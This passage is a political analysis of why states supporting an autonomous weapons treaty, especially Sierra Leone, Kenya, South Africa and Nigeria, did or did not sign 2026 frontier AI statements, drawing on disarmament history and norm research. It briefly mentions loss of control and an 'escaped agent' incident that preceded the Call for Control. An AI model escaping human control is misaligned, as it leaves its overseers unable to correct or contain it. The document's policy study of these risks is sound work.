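On 17 and 18 April 2024, representatives of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) met in Freetown, Sierra Leone. Stop Killer Robots' *ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué* describes the conference as the first African meeting on autonomous weapons. Sierra Leone's mission in Geneva had led the preparations, so the idea came from diplomats already working on the treaty talks. Before the meeting, Ambassador Gberie promised that his country would engage constructively in talks on a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control, according to the local broadcaster AYV News.

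In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), the representatives committed to supporting "the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument" with specific prohibitions and regulations. This is the fourth step on the weapons scale. They also promised to work towards a common regional position.

These states worried mainly about proliferation. They expected autonomous weapons to become easy to copy and trade, and feared that criminal networks, terrorists and other armed groups would get hold of them. They also recalled that poorly regulated arms traffic had already made the region's conflicts worse. Sierra Leone, the host, had itself been through a civil war from 1991 to 2002. Austria's diplomats talk more about human dignity and the weapons' unpredictability.

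The proliferation argument would extend quite easily to some frontier models. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy it, and users can remove its safeguards. In the Paris Declaration, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, developers acknowledge this risk but also want to preserve the benefits of openly published models. A government that fears the spread of a weapon could also object to the release of a model that helps people build it.

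The representatives in Freetown asked for prohibitions on autonomous weapons but did not connect them to limits on frontier AI. In the same short document, they asked for a fairer share of AI's other uses. They wrote that AI and related technologies could support growth and improve lives "if equitably developed and shared", and that unequal development could worsen existing inequalities.

The communiqué is strong evidence of Sierra Leone's position but weaker evidence of each neighbour's, because it doesn't list who attended. Mali and Niger had voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons less than six months before the communiqué. Both also announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS.

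### Sierra Leone's view of technology

President Julius Maada Bio opened the conference with a speech published as *Keynote Address by His Excellency Brigadier General (Retired) Dr. Julius Maada Bio* (2024). He said that Sierra Leone had played a pivotal role in drafting the 2023 resolution, which it also co-sponsored. He credited Costa Rica and the Caribbean states with encouraging his government to look for a regional approach.

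"Our concern is not advanced technology and innovation," Bio told the delegates. He pointed to Sierra Leone's Directorate of Science, Technology and Innovation, which his government set up in 2018, as part of its plan for growth and equitable access to technology. The country's 2019 national innovation and digital strategy likewise focuses mostly on using technology to improve public services, and the president's website lists technology and infrastructure among the government's five main priorities. These policies fall outside the four-step scale because they place no requirements on frontier developers.

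Bio said that governance should keep up with technological change, "particularly" in the use of AI in weapons. That principle could also justify limits on frontier AI, but he wanted to protect the existing laws of war rather than slow down AI research.

Sierra Leone also sat on the Security Council in 2024 and 2025. Bio told the Freetown conference that the seat gave his country a platform to argue for a rules-based world order. When the Council discussed AI on 19 December 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said there was "no question" that AI would at some point match and surpass human intellect, according to a United Nations press summary.

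The official record of the UN Security Council includes statements on the subject by two other elected members. Of the two, only South Korea, which opposes an autonomous weapons treaty, raised loss of control. It warned that future threats could come from "AI being out of human control" as well as from people who abuse it. Mozambique asked for legally binding standards on the use of AI in armed conflict, and for technology transfer, technical support and training for young people in developing countries. Like the representatives in Freetown, it wanted rules for military AI and help with other uses of AI.

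Sierra Leone's Council term had ended by September 2026, when the Council held its briefing on frontier AI. Sierra Leone could still join the discussion at the Paris meeting in November, which included several of the companies that build the models.

### The signature in Paris

The Paris Declaration lists countries rather than people, but it describes the government signatories as heads of state and government. Sierra Leone's president holds both offices, so President Bio presumably signed. He may not have travelled to Paris, since some participants joined online. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports that about 50 people took part in person or online, including heads of government, heads of AI laboratories and researchers. Only nine states and nine companies signed, so not every participant did, although many of the researchers probably had no institution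 to sign for.

In the headline of an undated press release, *Sierra Leone's President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*, Bio's office summed up his position as a call for more cooperation on frontier AI security and a greater African voice in global governance. Neither demand would limit what companies may build. The call for cooperation is consistent with the declaration's commitments, which are mostly second-step.

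The declaration itself gives Sierra Leone no funding and no promise of access to particular models. It does contain a few things that a country without a frontier developer might want:

- The signatories recognise that existing testing networks can make evaluation methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions.
- They plan a public repository, which could include testing tools and risk assessments.
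- The clause on legal accountability for large-scale damage also covers harm that crosses borders.

The last of these may matter most to Sierra Leone. If an American company's model disrupted a bank or hospital in Freetown, the government would have little power over the company and would probably need help from a foreign court or regulator. But the clause is only a recognition that such rules are needed and doesn't give anyone a right to compensation.

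### Kenya's record in AI testing

President William Ruto of Kenya signed the Call for Control on its first day. The evidence that Kenya supports a weapons treaty comes mainly from statements by the African Group, so Kenya's own commitment is harder to judge than Sierra Leone's. The Freetown communiqué cites the group's 2018 statement and another from 2021, in which the group told the Geneva talks that it wanted a new binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations.

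Kenya has also worked on military AI with governments that oppose a treaty. In September 2024 it co-hosted a summit on responsible military AI in Seoul with South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The summit produced a non-binding blueprint for action. Every co-host except South Korea later signed at least one of the 2026 frontier AI statements. Kenya's contacts from these meetings may have influenced its decision to sign as much as its position on a treaty did.

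The Call gives only Ruto's name and title, not his reasons for signing, but Kenya's earlier actions suggest a real interest in testing. In November 2024 it was the only African founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models. The Paris signatories hope the network, since renamed, will spread evaluation methods to more regions. Ruto's endorsement of independent testing in September 2026 therefore continued an existing policy.

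Kenya's national AI strategy, published in March 2025, concentrates instead on infrastructure, data, and research and innovation, with the aim of making the country a leading AI hub. Stricter testing of American models would hinder this plan very little. A cap might hinder it more if Kenyan companies expected to build their products on the next generation of those models. President Ruto has signed a statement in favour of testing but has not had to decide on a cap.

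### South Africa's two roles

South Africa's position on a weapons treaty is better documented than Kenya's because South Africa argued for a binding instrument in its own name, in Geneva in 2021 and in Vienna in 2024. President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Call, as Ruto did, and the text includes no separate explanation from either of them.

Access to AI was a prominent theme of South Africa's G20 presidency in 2025. South Africa set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development, and the leaders' declaration from the November summit in Johannesburg welcomed an "AI for Africa" initiative. The initiative is meant to improve the continent's access to computing power, skills and datasets, and contains no restriction on frontier developers.

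The Call did not require Ramaphosa to give up this agenda. In the text from the President of Finland, the leaders promise that stronger oversight will not make access to AI more unequal, and they ask governments to ensure that every region has scientific capacity and expertise. A South African official could reasonably have read these lines as support for what the country had been asking for in the G20.

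Personal contact may also have mattered. Støre and Stubb were both guests at the Johannesburg summit ten months before they launched the Call, so they would have had no trouble reaching Ramaphosa. This may help explain why South Africa was on the launch list and most of its neighbours were not, though it doesn't make his signature insincere.

### Nigeria as a comparison

Nigeria also supports a weapons treaty, as a member of ECOWAS, and in September 2026 it hosted the New York forum where ministers urged negotiations. But it did not sign the Paris Declaration and is not on the early lists for the Call.

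Nigeria has signed frontier AI statements before. It was one of three African states, along with Kenya and Rwanda, that signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. Its development agenda also resembles Kenya's. The government began a programme in 2023 to train three million technical workers and published a draft national AI strategy in 2024.

Putting development first does not explain why Nigeria didn't sign the Call, because Kenya has a similar AI plan and did sign. A simpler explanation would be that an invitation never reached the right office in Abuja, though there is no direct evidence of that either.

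### Three readings of a signature

An African government might have signed in 2026 because it was worried about frontier AI, wanted a say in decisions about AI, or wanted good relations with the governments that organised the statement. It could have had more than one of these motives, but only a worried government is likely to press for stricter rules once it takes part in those decisions.

The most literal reading is that the three governments are concerned about the risk. Sierra Leone signed a text that names loss of control as one of the risks, and Bio's office put frontier AI security in its headline. Kenya's membership of the testing network is better evidence than its signature, because membership involves continuing work and began almost two years before the Call. For South Africa, there is less evidence beyond the Call itself. None of the three governments is on record in these texts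 as wanting more than the other signatories agreed to, though an especially alarmed government might be expected to want more.

For Sierra Leone, the wish for a say in global decisions is the best-documented motive. In his 2024 speech, Bio urged West African states to take part in shaping global norms and "not be mere recipients, targets or beneficiaries of them". He also coordinates the African Union's committee of ten states on Security Council reform, which seeks better African representation. "The reform of the Security Council is not a favour to Africa," he said in the Office of the President of Sierra Leone's *Sierra Leone's President Julius Maada Bio Calls For An AU–EU Partnership* (2025). His office extended the same cause to frontier AI in a headline demanding a greater African voice.

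The partnership reading has some circumstantial support. Macron had spent part of 2026 courting African governments. Newsday (2026) reports that in Addis Ababa in May he discussed Africa's representation on the Security Council with Ethiopia's prime minister, the head of the African Union Commission and Guterres. Bio is campaigning for that representation, so he had a reason to help Macron make the Paris meeting a success.

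But other governments with close links to France did not sign in Paris. *Senegal's President Meets Macron in Paris* (Diarra, 2026) reports that President Bassirou Diomaye Faye met Macron at the Élysée on 9 November, the day of the declaration, and discussed trade, a joint government seminar and the Youth Olympics. Kenya did not sign either, although it had been planning partnerships with France before their Africa Forward Summit (*Kenya and France pave the way for future-oriented partnerships for innovation*, The Sierra Leone Telegraph, 2026). A good relationship with the host was evidently not enough to get a government to sign. It could still have helped in Bio's case, since Faye may not have been invited to the AI talks and Ruto had already signed the Call.

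Bio may also have had a financial motive. On 3 October, The Sierra Leone Telegraph reported in a headline that the EU was stopping aid to Sierra Leone. If that is right, Bio had another reason to be on good terms with European leaders five weeks later. But neither the headline nor the declaration links the aid to AI, so this is a guess about his motive and much weaker evidence than his own statements.

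The best-supported explanation for Sierra Leone's position is that it wants a say in the decisions. The evidence of concern about the risk, or at least of an interest in measuring it, is strongest for Kenya. South Africa's motives are harder to separate because the Call included both oversight and a promise about access.

### Do African treaty supporters put development first?

The table compares the four main cases. Its last column gives the highest step each state has reached by signing a statement on frontier AI.

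| State | Support for a weapons treaty | 2026 frontier AI statement | Main aim of its AI policy | Highest step on frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sierra Leone | Champion | Paris Declaration | Digital public services and access | Second, perhaps third |
| Kenya | Supporter through the African Group | Call for Control | Becoming a leading AI hub | Third in a weak form |
| South Africa | Supporter in its own name | Call for Control | Computing power, skills and data for Africa | Third in a weak form |
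| Nigeria | Supporter, arguably a champion | Neither, on the early lists | Technical training and a domestic AI industry | Second at most |

These governments' policies do put development first. All four plan to expand the use of AI, and in the texts considered here none has asked for a cap, pause or licence for frontier developers. Sierra Leone and Nigeria, which have done the most to promote a weapons treaty, rank slightly below the other two in support for limits on frontier AI. That difference means little with only four states, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if leadership on weapons led to support for limits on frontier AI.

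African states as a group were also less likely to sign. Three of the 54 (about 6 per cent) signed the Call at its launch or the Paris Declaration, compared with 21 of the other 141 states (about 15 per cent). If these 24 signatories were a random draw from all states, three or fewer would be African about one time in eighteen. The organisers did not draw names at random, though, and may never have invited some African governments.

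"Development before limits" also implies that these governments chose between the two, which the 2026 statements did not require. The Freetown communiqué shows that West African governments will ask for strict prohibitions on a technology when they expect mostly harm from it. A proposal to stop companies from releasing models that help armed groups build weapons would be a fairer test, because it would involve both the proliferation risk those governments fear and the technology they want to share.

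## Explanations for the pattern

Governments that favour an autonomous weapons treaty signed the 2026 frontier AI statements about as often as other governments. As far as the public record shows, no treaty champion has asked on its own initiative for a cap, a pause or a licence for frontier developers. The history of earlier weapons treaties helps explain why, because most of the champions also worked on those.

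### From landmines to autonomous weapons

In 1996 the CCW parties revised their rules on landmines, and the result disappointed governments that wanted a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a treaty banning landmines. Austria wrote the first draft and Norway hosted the final negotiations. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed on 3 and 4 December 1997.

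The mine-clearance charity MAG credits the 1997 landmine ban treaty with inspiring the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway started the cluster munitions talks outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), with a core group of Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. Costa Rica hosted a regional meeting, and Sierra Leone was one of the first four states to ratify. In 2016 Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the General Assembly resolution that opened negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban. A Costa Rican ambassador presided over the negotiations, and 122 states voted for the text in July 2017.

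The table compares membership of these treaties among the ten treaty champions and the 20 states that signed the Call for Control at its launch. The totals are approximate, and a state that has signed without ratifying doesn't count as a member.

| Treaty | Members, and share of all states | Champions (of 10) | Launch signatories of the Call (of 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmines, 1997 | About 160 (82%) | 10 | 13 (65%) |
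| Cluster munitions, 2008 | About 110 (56%) | 9 | 11 (55%) |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Over 70 (about 38%) | 8 | 3 (15%) |

The champions are clearly the old humanitarian disarmament coalition. The Call's signatories are a different group, since they joined the cluster munitions treaty at roughly the world rate and the other two treaties at lower rates. The gap is widest for the nuclear ban, which only Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa have joined among the signatories. No NATO member has joined the ban, because the alliance relies on nuclear deterrence, and 11 of the 20 launch signatories are in NATO, including Norway and Finland, which opened the Call.

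Jonas Gahr Støre complicates the contrast. He was Norway's foreign minister when it launched the cluster munitions talks, so he knew how a small group of governments can start a treaty without the major powers. At the first meeting in Oslo, in February 2007, 46 states committed to concluding a binding instrument by the end of 2008. The Call for Control has no such commitment and no deadline. Støre evidently didn't try to repeat the method, perhaps because a ban that the United States and China ignored would be of little use for frontier AI.

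### Three signatories that left the landmine treaty

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty. The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026, and Finland, Estonia and Latvia signed the Call seven months later.

Finland joined the landmine ban treaty only in 2012. In April 2025, Prime Minister Petteri Orpo announced that Finland would leave it and spend an extra €3 billion on defence (Helsinki Times, *Finland plans to exit landmine ban and raise defence budget*, 2025). Orpo later signed the Call alongside President Stubb. Finland now plans to buy one million anti-personnel mines for €100 million, with production to begin in 2028 (Zaghloul, *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, 2026). Overton warns that the plan could harm civilians and reverse decades of humanitarian progress (*Finland’s plan to acquire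 one million landmines*, 2026).

Finland can consistently ask the world to control one dangerous technology while ordering a million mines, though there is some tension between the two. It has a 1,300-kilometre border with Russia and believes it needs the mines, whereas supporting the Call does not require it to give up anything it needs for defence. The three withdrawals suggest that a government's support for restraint depends heavily on what it would have to give up, so support for the Call does not show whether a government would accept limits that required a sacrifice.

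The withdrawals don't seem to predict who signed the Call, though. Lithuania and Poland left the treaty for much the same reasons, but neither is on the launch list. All five states that withdrew belong to both the EU and NATO, whose members signed at a high rate anyway.

### Research on norms and campaigns

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), describe how a new standard of behaviour spreads among states. A few persuaders promote it, and support grows slowly at first. Once enough states have accepted it, rarely fewer than a third, many others follow because they want to look respectable. About two-thirds of states support an autonomous weapons treaty, whereas the Call had 24 states, or 12 per cent, in its first days. On this account, the champions may be silent on frontier AI only because the norm of limiting it is new.

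Finnemore and Sikkink also argue that a norm achieves little without certain states. For frontier AI, these are the United States and China. Their refusal to sign weakens other states' incentive to sign.

Critics reply that this model makes progress look too automatic, because opponents also organise. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes the "counter-norm tactics" expected of the United States and Russia at the November conference: voluntary measures, a consensus rule that gives each a veto, and no firm deadline. The two states got much of this, despite two-thirds support for a treaty. The landmine withdrawals also show that states can abandon a norm decades after accepting it.

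Charli Carpenter's *"Lost" Causes* (2014) examines an earlier stage, when campaigners decide which problems to take up. Carpenter found that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers, and that an issue may go nowhere until one of them adopts it. In one of the cases, a small group of academics had been warning about autonomous weapons since 2009, but the issue took off only after Human Rights Watch adopted it in 2012. If Carpenter is right, humanitarian disarmament states will hear little about frontier AI from their usual partners until a gatekeeper takes an interest. But frontier AI has reached heads of government through scientists, company executives and well-publicised incidents. This casts doubt on whether gatekeepers are essential, though it may also explain why the issue reached different governments.

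Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), argue that campaigners copied methods from the campaign against landmines that suit autonomous weapons badly. Autonomy is a function that many weapons could have, not an object that one can photograph and count like a landmine. Landmines also had many visible victims. In an earlier article, Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to emphasise human dignity instead. One reply is that support for a treaty kept growing anyway, although the weak result in November 2026 favours their argument. Their advice would also make the case harder to extend to frontier AI, because an argument that no machine should choose a person to kill has little to do with a language model that targets nobody.

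### Five explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | Prediction |
| --- | --- |
| A shared principle of human control | Treaty supporters back frontier AI limits more often than treaty opponents do |
| Low cost | States accept limits on technology they don't make and resist limits on their own |
| Wealth and EU membership | Rich and European states sign frontier AI texts whatever their position on weapons |
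| No identifiable victims | Humanitarian disarmament states stay quiet until frontier AI injures people |
| Separate ministries and forums | States connect the causes only where the same people handle both |

The explanations can all be partly true. The first predicts that support for an autonomous weapons treaty will carry over to limits on frontier AI, but little of it has. The others offer reasons for this gap.

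### Principle and cost

A shared principle behind support for both kinds of limits explains the pattern poorly. Australia, Estonia, Japan and the United Kingdom all oppose a weapons treaty, yet each signed at least one of the two frontier AI statements. Seven of the ten states that champion the treaty signed neither statement, according to the early lists of signatories.

A narrower principle about killing fits the pattern better. At the New York forum in September 2026, Eduardo Sanchez of Mexico's foreign ministry said, "We cannot delegate matters of life and death to an algorithm," according to the Future of Life Institute. A government can hold that principle firmly without taking a view on how large a model OpenAI may train.

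Britain's position can also be consistent. Britain argues that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, while no comparable body of international law governs the training of frontier models. A British official could therefore want humans to control both and still see a need for new rules only for frontier models. Treaty supporters would object that existing law leaves gaps for weapons too, but that disagreement is more about the law than about human control.

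States' positions on weapons treaties are well explained by what they would have to give up. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states favour a binding agreement, while countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, are reluctant. Brazil is a good test because it champions a treaty on autonomous weapons but never joined the one on cluster munitions, which Brazilian companies have produced. Finland's record on landmines also fits this explanation.

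The idea that states back limits on frontier AI when they have little to lose correctly predicts that the United States and China would stay away from the Call. But it also seems to predict that nearly everyone else would sign, since around 190 countries have no leading developer, and most did not. France, Canada and Britain all signed in Paris, although they have more to lose because they are home to the headquarters of Mistral, Cohere and Google DeepMind. Having little to lose appears to make it possible for a government to support limits, but doesn't give it a reason to.

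The explanation might still hold if we count other drawbacks, such as annoying Washington or losing access to better models, which is the main worry of states that put equity first. Both are plausible, but with enough hidden drawbacks, the explanation would fit any list of signatories.

### Wealth, the EU and NATO

The next table covers the 27 states that signed either statement, counting the four that reportedly joined the Call by 24 September.

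| Membership | States | Signed either statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU and NATO | 23 | 10 (43%) |
| EU only | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| NATO only | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| Neither | 159 | 10 (6%) |

This is by far the strongest pattern in the signatures. States in the EU, NATO or both signed about seven times as often as other states. The EU's AI Act can't be the whole explanation, because NATO members outside the EU signed at least as often as EU members. NATO membership can't be either, because Austria and Ireland signed without being members. Only 13 states belong to just one of the two organisations, so we can't tell which membership matters more, or whether members signed more often only because Støre and Stubb know their leaders.

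The Paris declaration shows the same tilt. An early version published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists six states, all in NATO except Bahrain. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom were not yet on it. The text describes the list as open and "being updated", so these three states, which include the one treaty champion and both treaty opponents, presumably joined a little later.

High-income countries were also more likely to sign. They make up about three-quarters of the 27 signatories by the World Bank's classification, and roughly a third of all high-income countries signed. Six of the ten champions are high-income (Austria, Belgium, Costa Rica, Ireland, New Zealand and Panama), and two of those six signed, about the same rate as for high-income countries overall.

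There are exceptions in both directions. Belgium is a rich EU and NATO member that champions a weapons treaty, but it is on neither early list. Sierra Leone is among the poorest countries in the world, but it signed in Paris. Wealth and alliances indicate which governments are usually asked to sign, and perhaps which have officials with time to read the text. They don't explain why a government would want a limit, and a government could sign without wanting one.

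### Victims

Campaigns have tended to succeed when they could point to bodily harm with a short chain of causes, as Margaret Keck and Sikkink argued in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). When a mine takes off someone's leg, the cause is obvious. Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest figure since 2020, according to Landmine Monitor data cited by Global Rift. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave evidence for the nuclear ban. Frontier AI has no equivalent group so far. People in the Australian health database lost some privacy and Hugging Face had to clean up its servers, but neither of these is a bodily harm.

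But governments haven't always waited for victims before acting. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, and the Belén states called for an autonomous weapons treaty in 2023, when there was little evidence of casualties.

Victims don't guarantee a treaty either. By the autumn of 2026 there were reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine, as Løvold notes, but the November conference still failed to commit to a treaty. By contrast, the Call followed an incident in which nobody was hurt. Australia signed it two days before its prime minister disclosed the intrusion into the health database.

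The lack of victims may still help explain why the champions in particular have been quiet. Their disarmament diplomats work with organisations that document injuries, so they don't hear from these organisations about a danger that has caused no casualties. The Call's signatories seem to have come to the issue through security and technology policy, where an escaped agent is alarming even if it has hurt no one.

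### Ministries and forums

Austria fits the explanation about separate ministries, since its foreign ministry and Chancellery pursue different aims on AI. Britain probably fits too, because its defence and foreign ministries handle autonomous weapons, while the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, belongs to the technology department.

Costa Rica's Maritza Chan Valverde handled both autonomous weapons and AI, yet the result was a panel with no power to recommend limits. As a facilitator she had little freedom to choose the outcome, but her case shows that giving one person both subjects isn't enough to produce limits. Norway's Støre had worked on cluster munitions, but the text Norway produced only asks states to "explore" an institution.

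The division of the issues between forums probably matters more. The CCW covers weapons, the Panel and the Dialogue exclude military AI, and summit hosts choose their own guests. A diplomat who wanted to raise both causes would often find that one of them was outside the forum's remit. However, any government could have raised both in the General Debate.

### Where the cases run out

It is hard to tell whether most supporters are acting on principle or because the limits would barely affect them. Sierra Leone has neither an autonomous weapons industry nor a frontier AI developer, so it would favour limits on both whether it cared about human control or just had nothing to lose. The ideal test would be a treaty champion with a leading AI developer, but there isn't one.

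Wealth, EU and NATO membership, and personal contact with the organisers all predict nearly the same list of countries. New Zealand is rich and well connected but belongs to neither the EU nor NATO. If it signed or explained why it hadn't, that could help distinguish between these explanations, although a single country would be limited evidence.

The explanations about victims and ministries overlap too. Disarmament diplomats are the officials most likely to think in terms of victims, so under either explanation we would expect champions to be slow to take up frontier AI. An accident with many casualties would distinguish the two. The lack of victims was probably the obstacle if disarmament ministries took up frontier AI after the accident, and probably wasn't if they left it to technology ministries.

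On present evidence, a broad principle of human control is the weakest of the five explanations for who signed. Alliances and contacts predict the signatures best. Cost best explains why states have not demanded a cap, but this explanation has not been tested rigorously, because no government has had to vote on a cap.

### The campaign organisations

Stop Killer Robots, which has more than 270 member organisations working across 70 countries, would be the obvious candidate if a gatekeeper connected the two causes. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* lists its aims as a treaty on autonomous weapons, human control over the use of force, and action against "digital dehumanisation", its term for technology that reduces people to data.

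Digital dehumanisation could cover some civilian AI, such as software that decides who receives welfare, but that concern is very different from losing control of AI. Stop Killer Robots lists race, gender, young people, technology workers and emerging military technology among its issues, but not frontier AI. The coalition may have a position on frontier AI, but if so, it doesn't campaign on it prominently.

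The Stop Killer Robots website hosts a short article by scientists who thought about the dangers of both autonomous weapons and advanced AI. They warn that success in creating AI might be the last big event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", and they give autonomous weapons as a near-term example. The coalition offers the article as a resource, so it is evidence that the connection between the two issues is old rather than that the campaign has adopted it.

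The two groups of campaigners mostly sign different documents. During the General Assembly's week of speeches in September 2026, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) welcomed the Call but asked governments to go considerably further. It urged them to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps to build its own successors, until it can be done safely, with a common threshold that outsiders can verify and an authority able to enforce the rules. By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed. Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and Article 36 were not among them, though they may not have been asked. The four civil society bodies on the early Paris list also came from AI safety and foreign policy research.

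The Future of Life Institute is the main exception. It co-sponsored the weapons forum in New York and signed the statement on self-improvement. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) wanted licensing and a halt to the most dangerous work. Aguirre also wanted every country to make AI companies liable for harm and exclude them from its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. The last demand is relevant to treaty champions because a country can exclude frontier developers from its market without having one of its own. Costa Rica would have little leverage from doing this, but the EU would have much more because of its larger market.

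The institute has also asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until it is reliably safe and controllable and has public support (Hardin 2026, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). This fourth-step demand takes almost the same form as a weapons ban.

Even this organisation usually keeps the causes apart in public. On 28 September it published its account of the weapons forum and a reply to the Call. In the reply, *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called for immediate limits on self-improvement and for investment in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China. The reply doesn't mention autonomous weapons, and the account of the forum doesn't mention frontier models. In November, the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic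 for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) three days before its statement on the failed weapons talks.

Some UN officials support both causes more openly. In September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked companies to limit recursive self-improvement. He also appealed strongly for rules on autonomous weapons before the Geneva conference, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026). His office covers any harm to human rights, whether a soldier or a software company causes it, so he has less reason than a disarmament diplomat to separate the two issues.

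### Should campaigners join the two causes?

The best argument for treating autonomous weapons and frontier AI as one policy issue is that the technologies already overlap. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, according to press reports that Hiebert cites, American forces used Anthropic's Claude to assess intelligence and plan strikes in Iran. OpenAI took over the contract and said its models would run only in the cloud, which it argued would keep them out of weapons.

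Two companies were in effect deciding how far militaries could use a frontier model in warfare. A weapons treaty would bind the army that used such a model, while a limit on frontier AI could bind the company that trained it. Governments that pursue only one of these measures may leave a gap, especially if a general-purpose model picks targets and a human approves them too quickly to judge them.

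There is also a political argument that treaty champions know how to build a coalition and negotiate without the major powers' consent, while the frontier AI cause has neither a coalition in Latin America nor a demand for binding rules. Finnemore and Sikkink observed that new norms spread more easily when advocates link them to accepted ones. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) takes this approach, citing past international agreements as precedents.

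The argument against adding frontier AI to the weapons talks is that they are already struggling with their current agenda. Blanchard points out in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that states still haven't fully agreed on how to define an autonomous weapon. They also disagree about whether rules should cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm, and whether to seek a treaty at once or proceed in smaller steps. Adding the training of language models would give the United States and Russia much more to object to. The two countries already raised enough objections in September that one person familiar with the talks described "death by a thousand paper cuts".

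Agreements also tend to lose support as they become more detailed. Hiebert reports that more than 60 countries endorsed a general blueprint on responsible military AI in 2024, but only 35 of 85 participants signed the more practical agreement that followed. Before the November conference, Løvold thought success would depend on the majority staying together. Frontier AI could divide that majority, because Brazil and Pakistan want both the technology and rules for it.

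The frontier AI cause could also lose supporters if it were combined with a weapons treaty in a joint text. Four of the 27 signatories oppose a weapons treaty and would be unlikely to sign. They include Britain and Japan, which have more technical expertise on frontier models than most of the other signatories.

After the November conference, Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere", according to the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). A new forum without a consensus rule would remove the veto, but states would still be split over access to AI. Negotiating weapons and frontier AI together therefore looks like a bad idea in either forum. This doesn't explain why no champion has proposed a separate text on frontier AI, which wouldn't affect the weapons talks.
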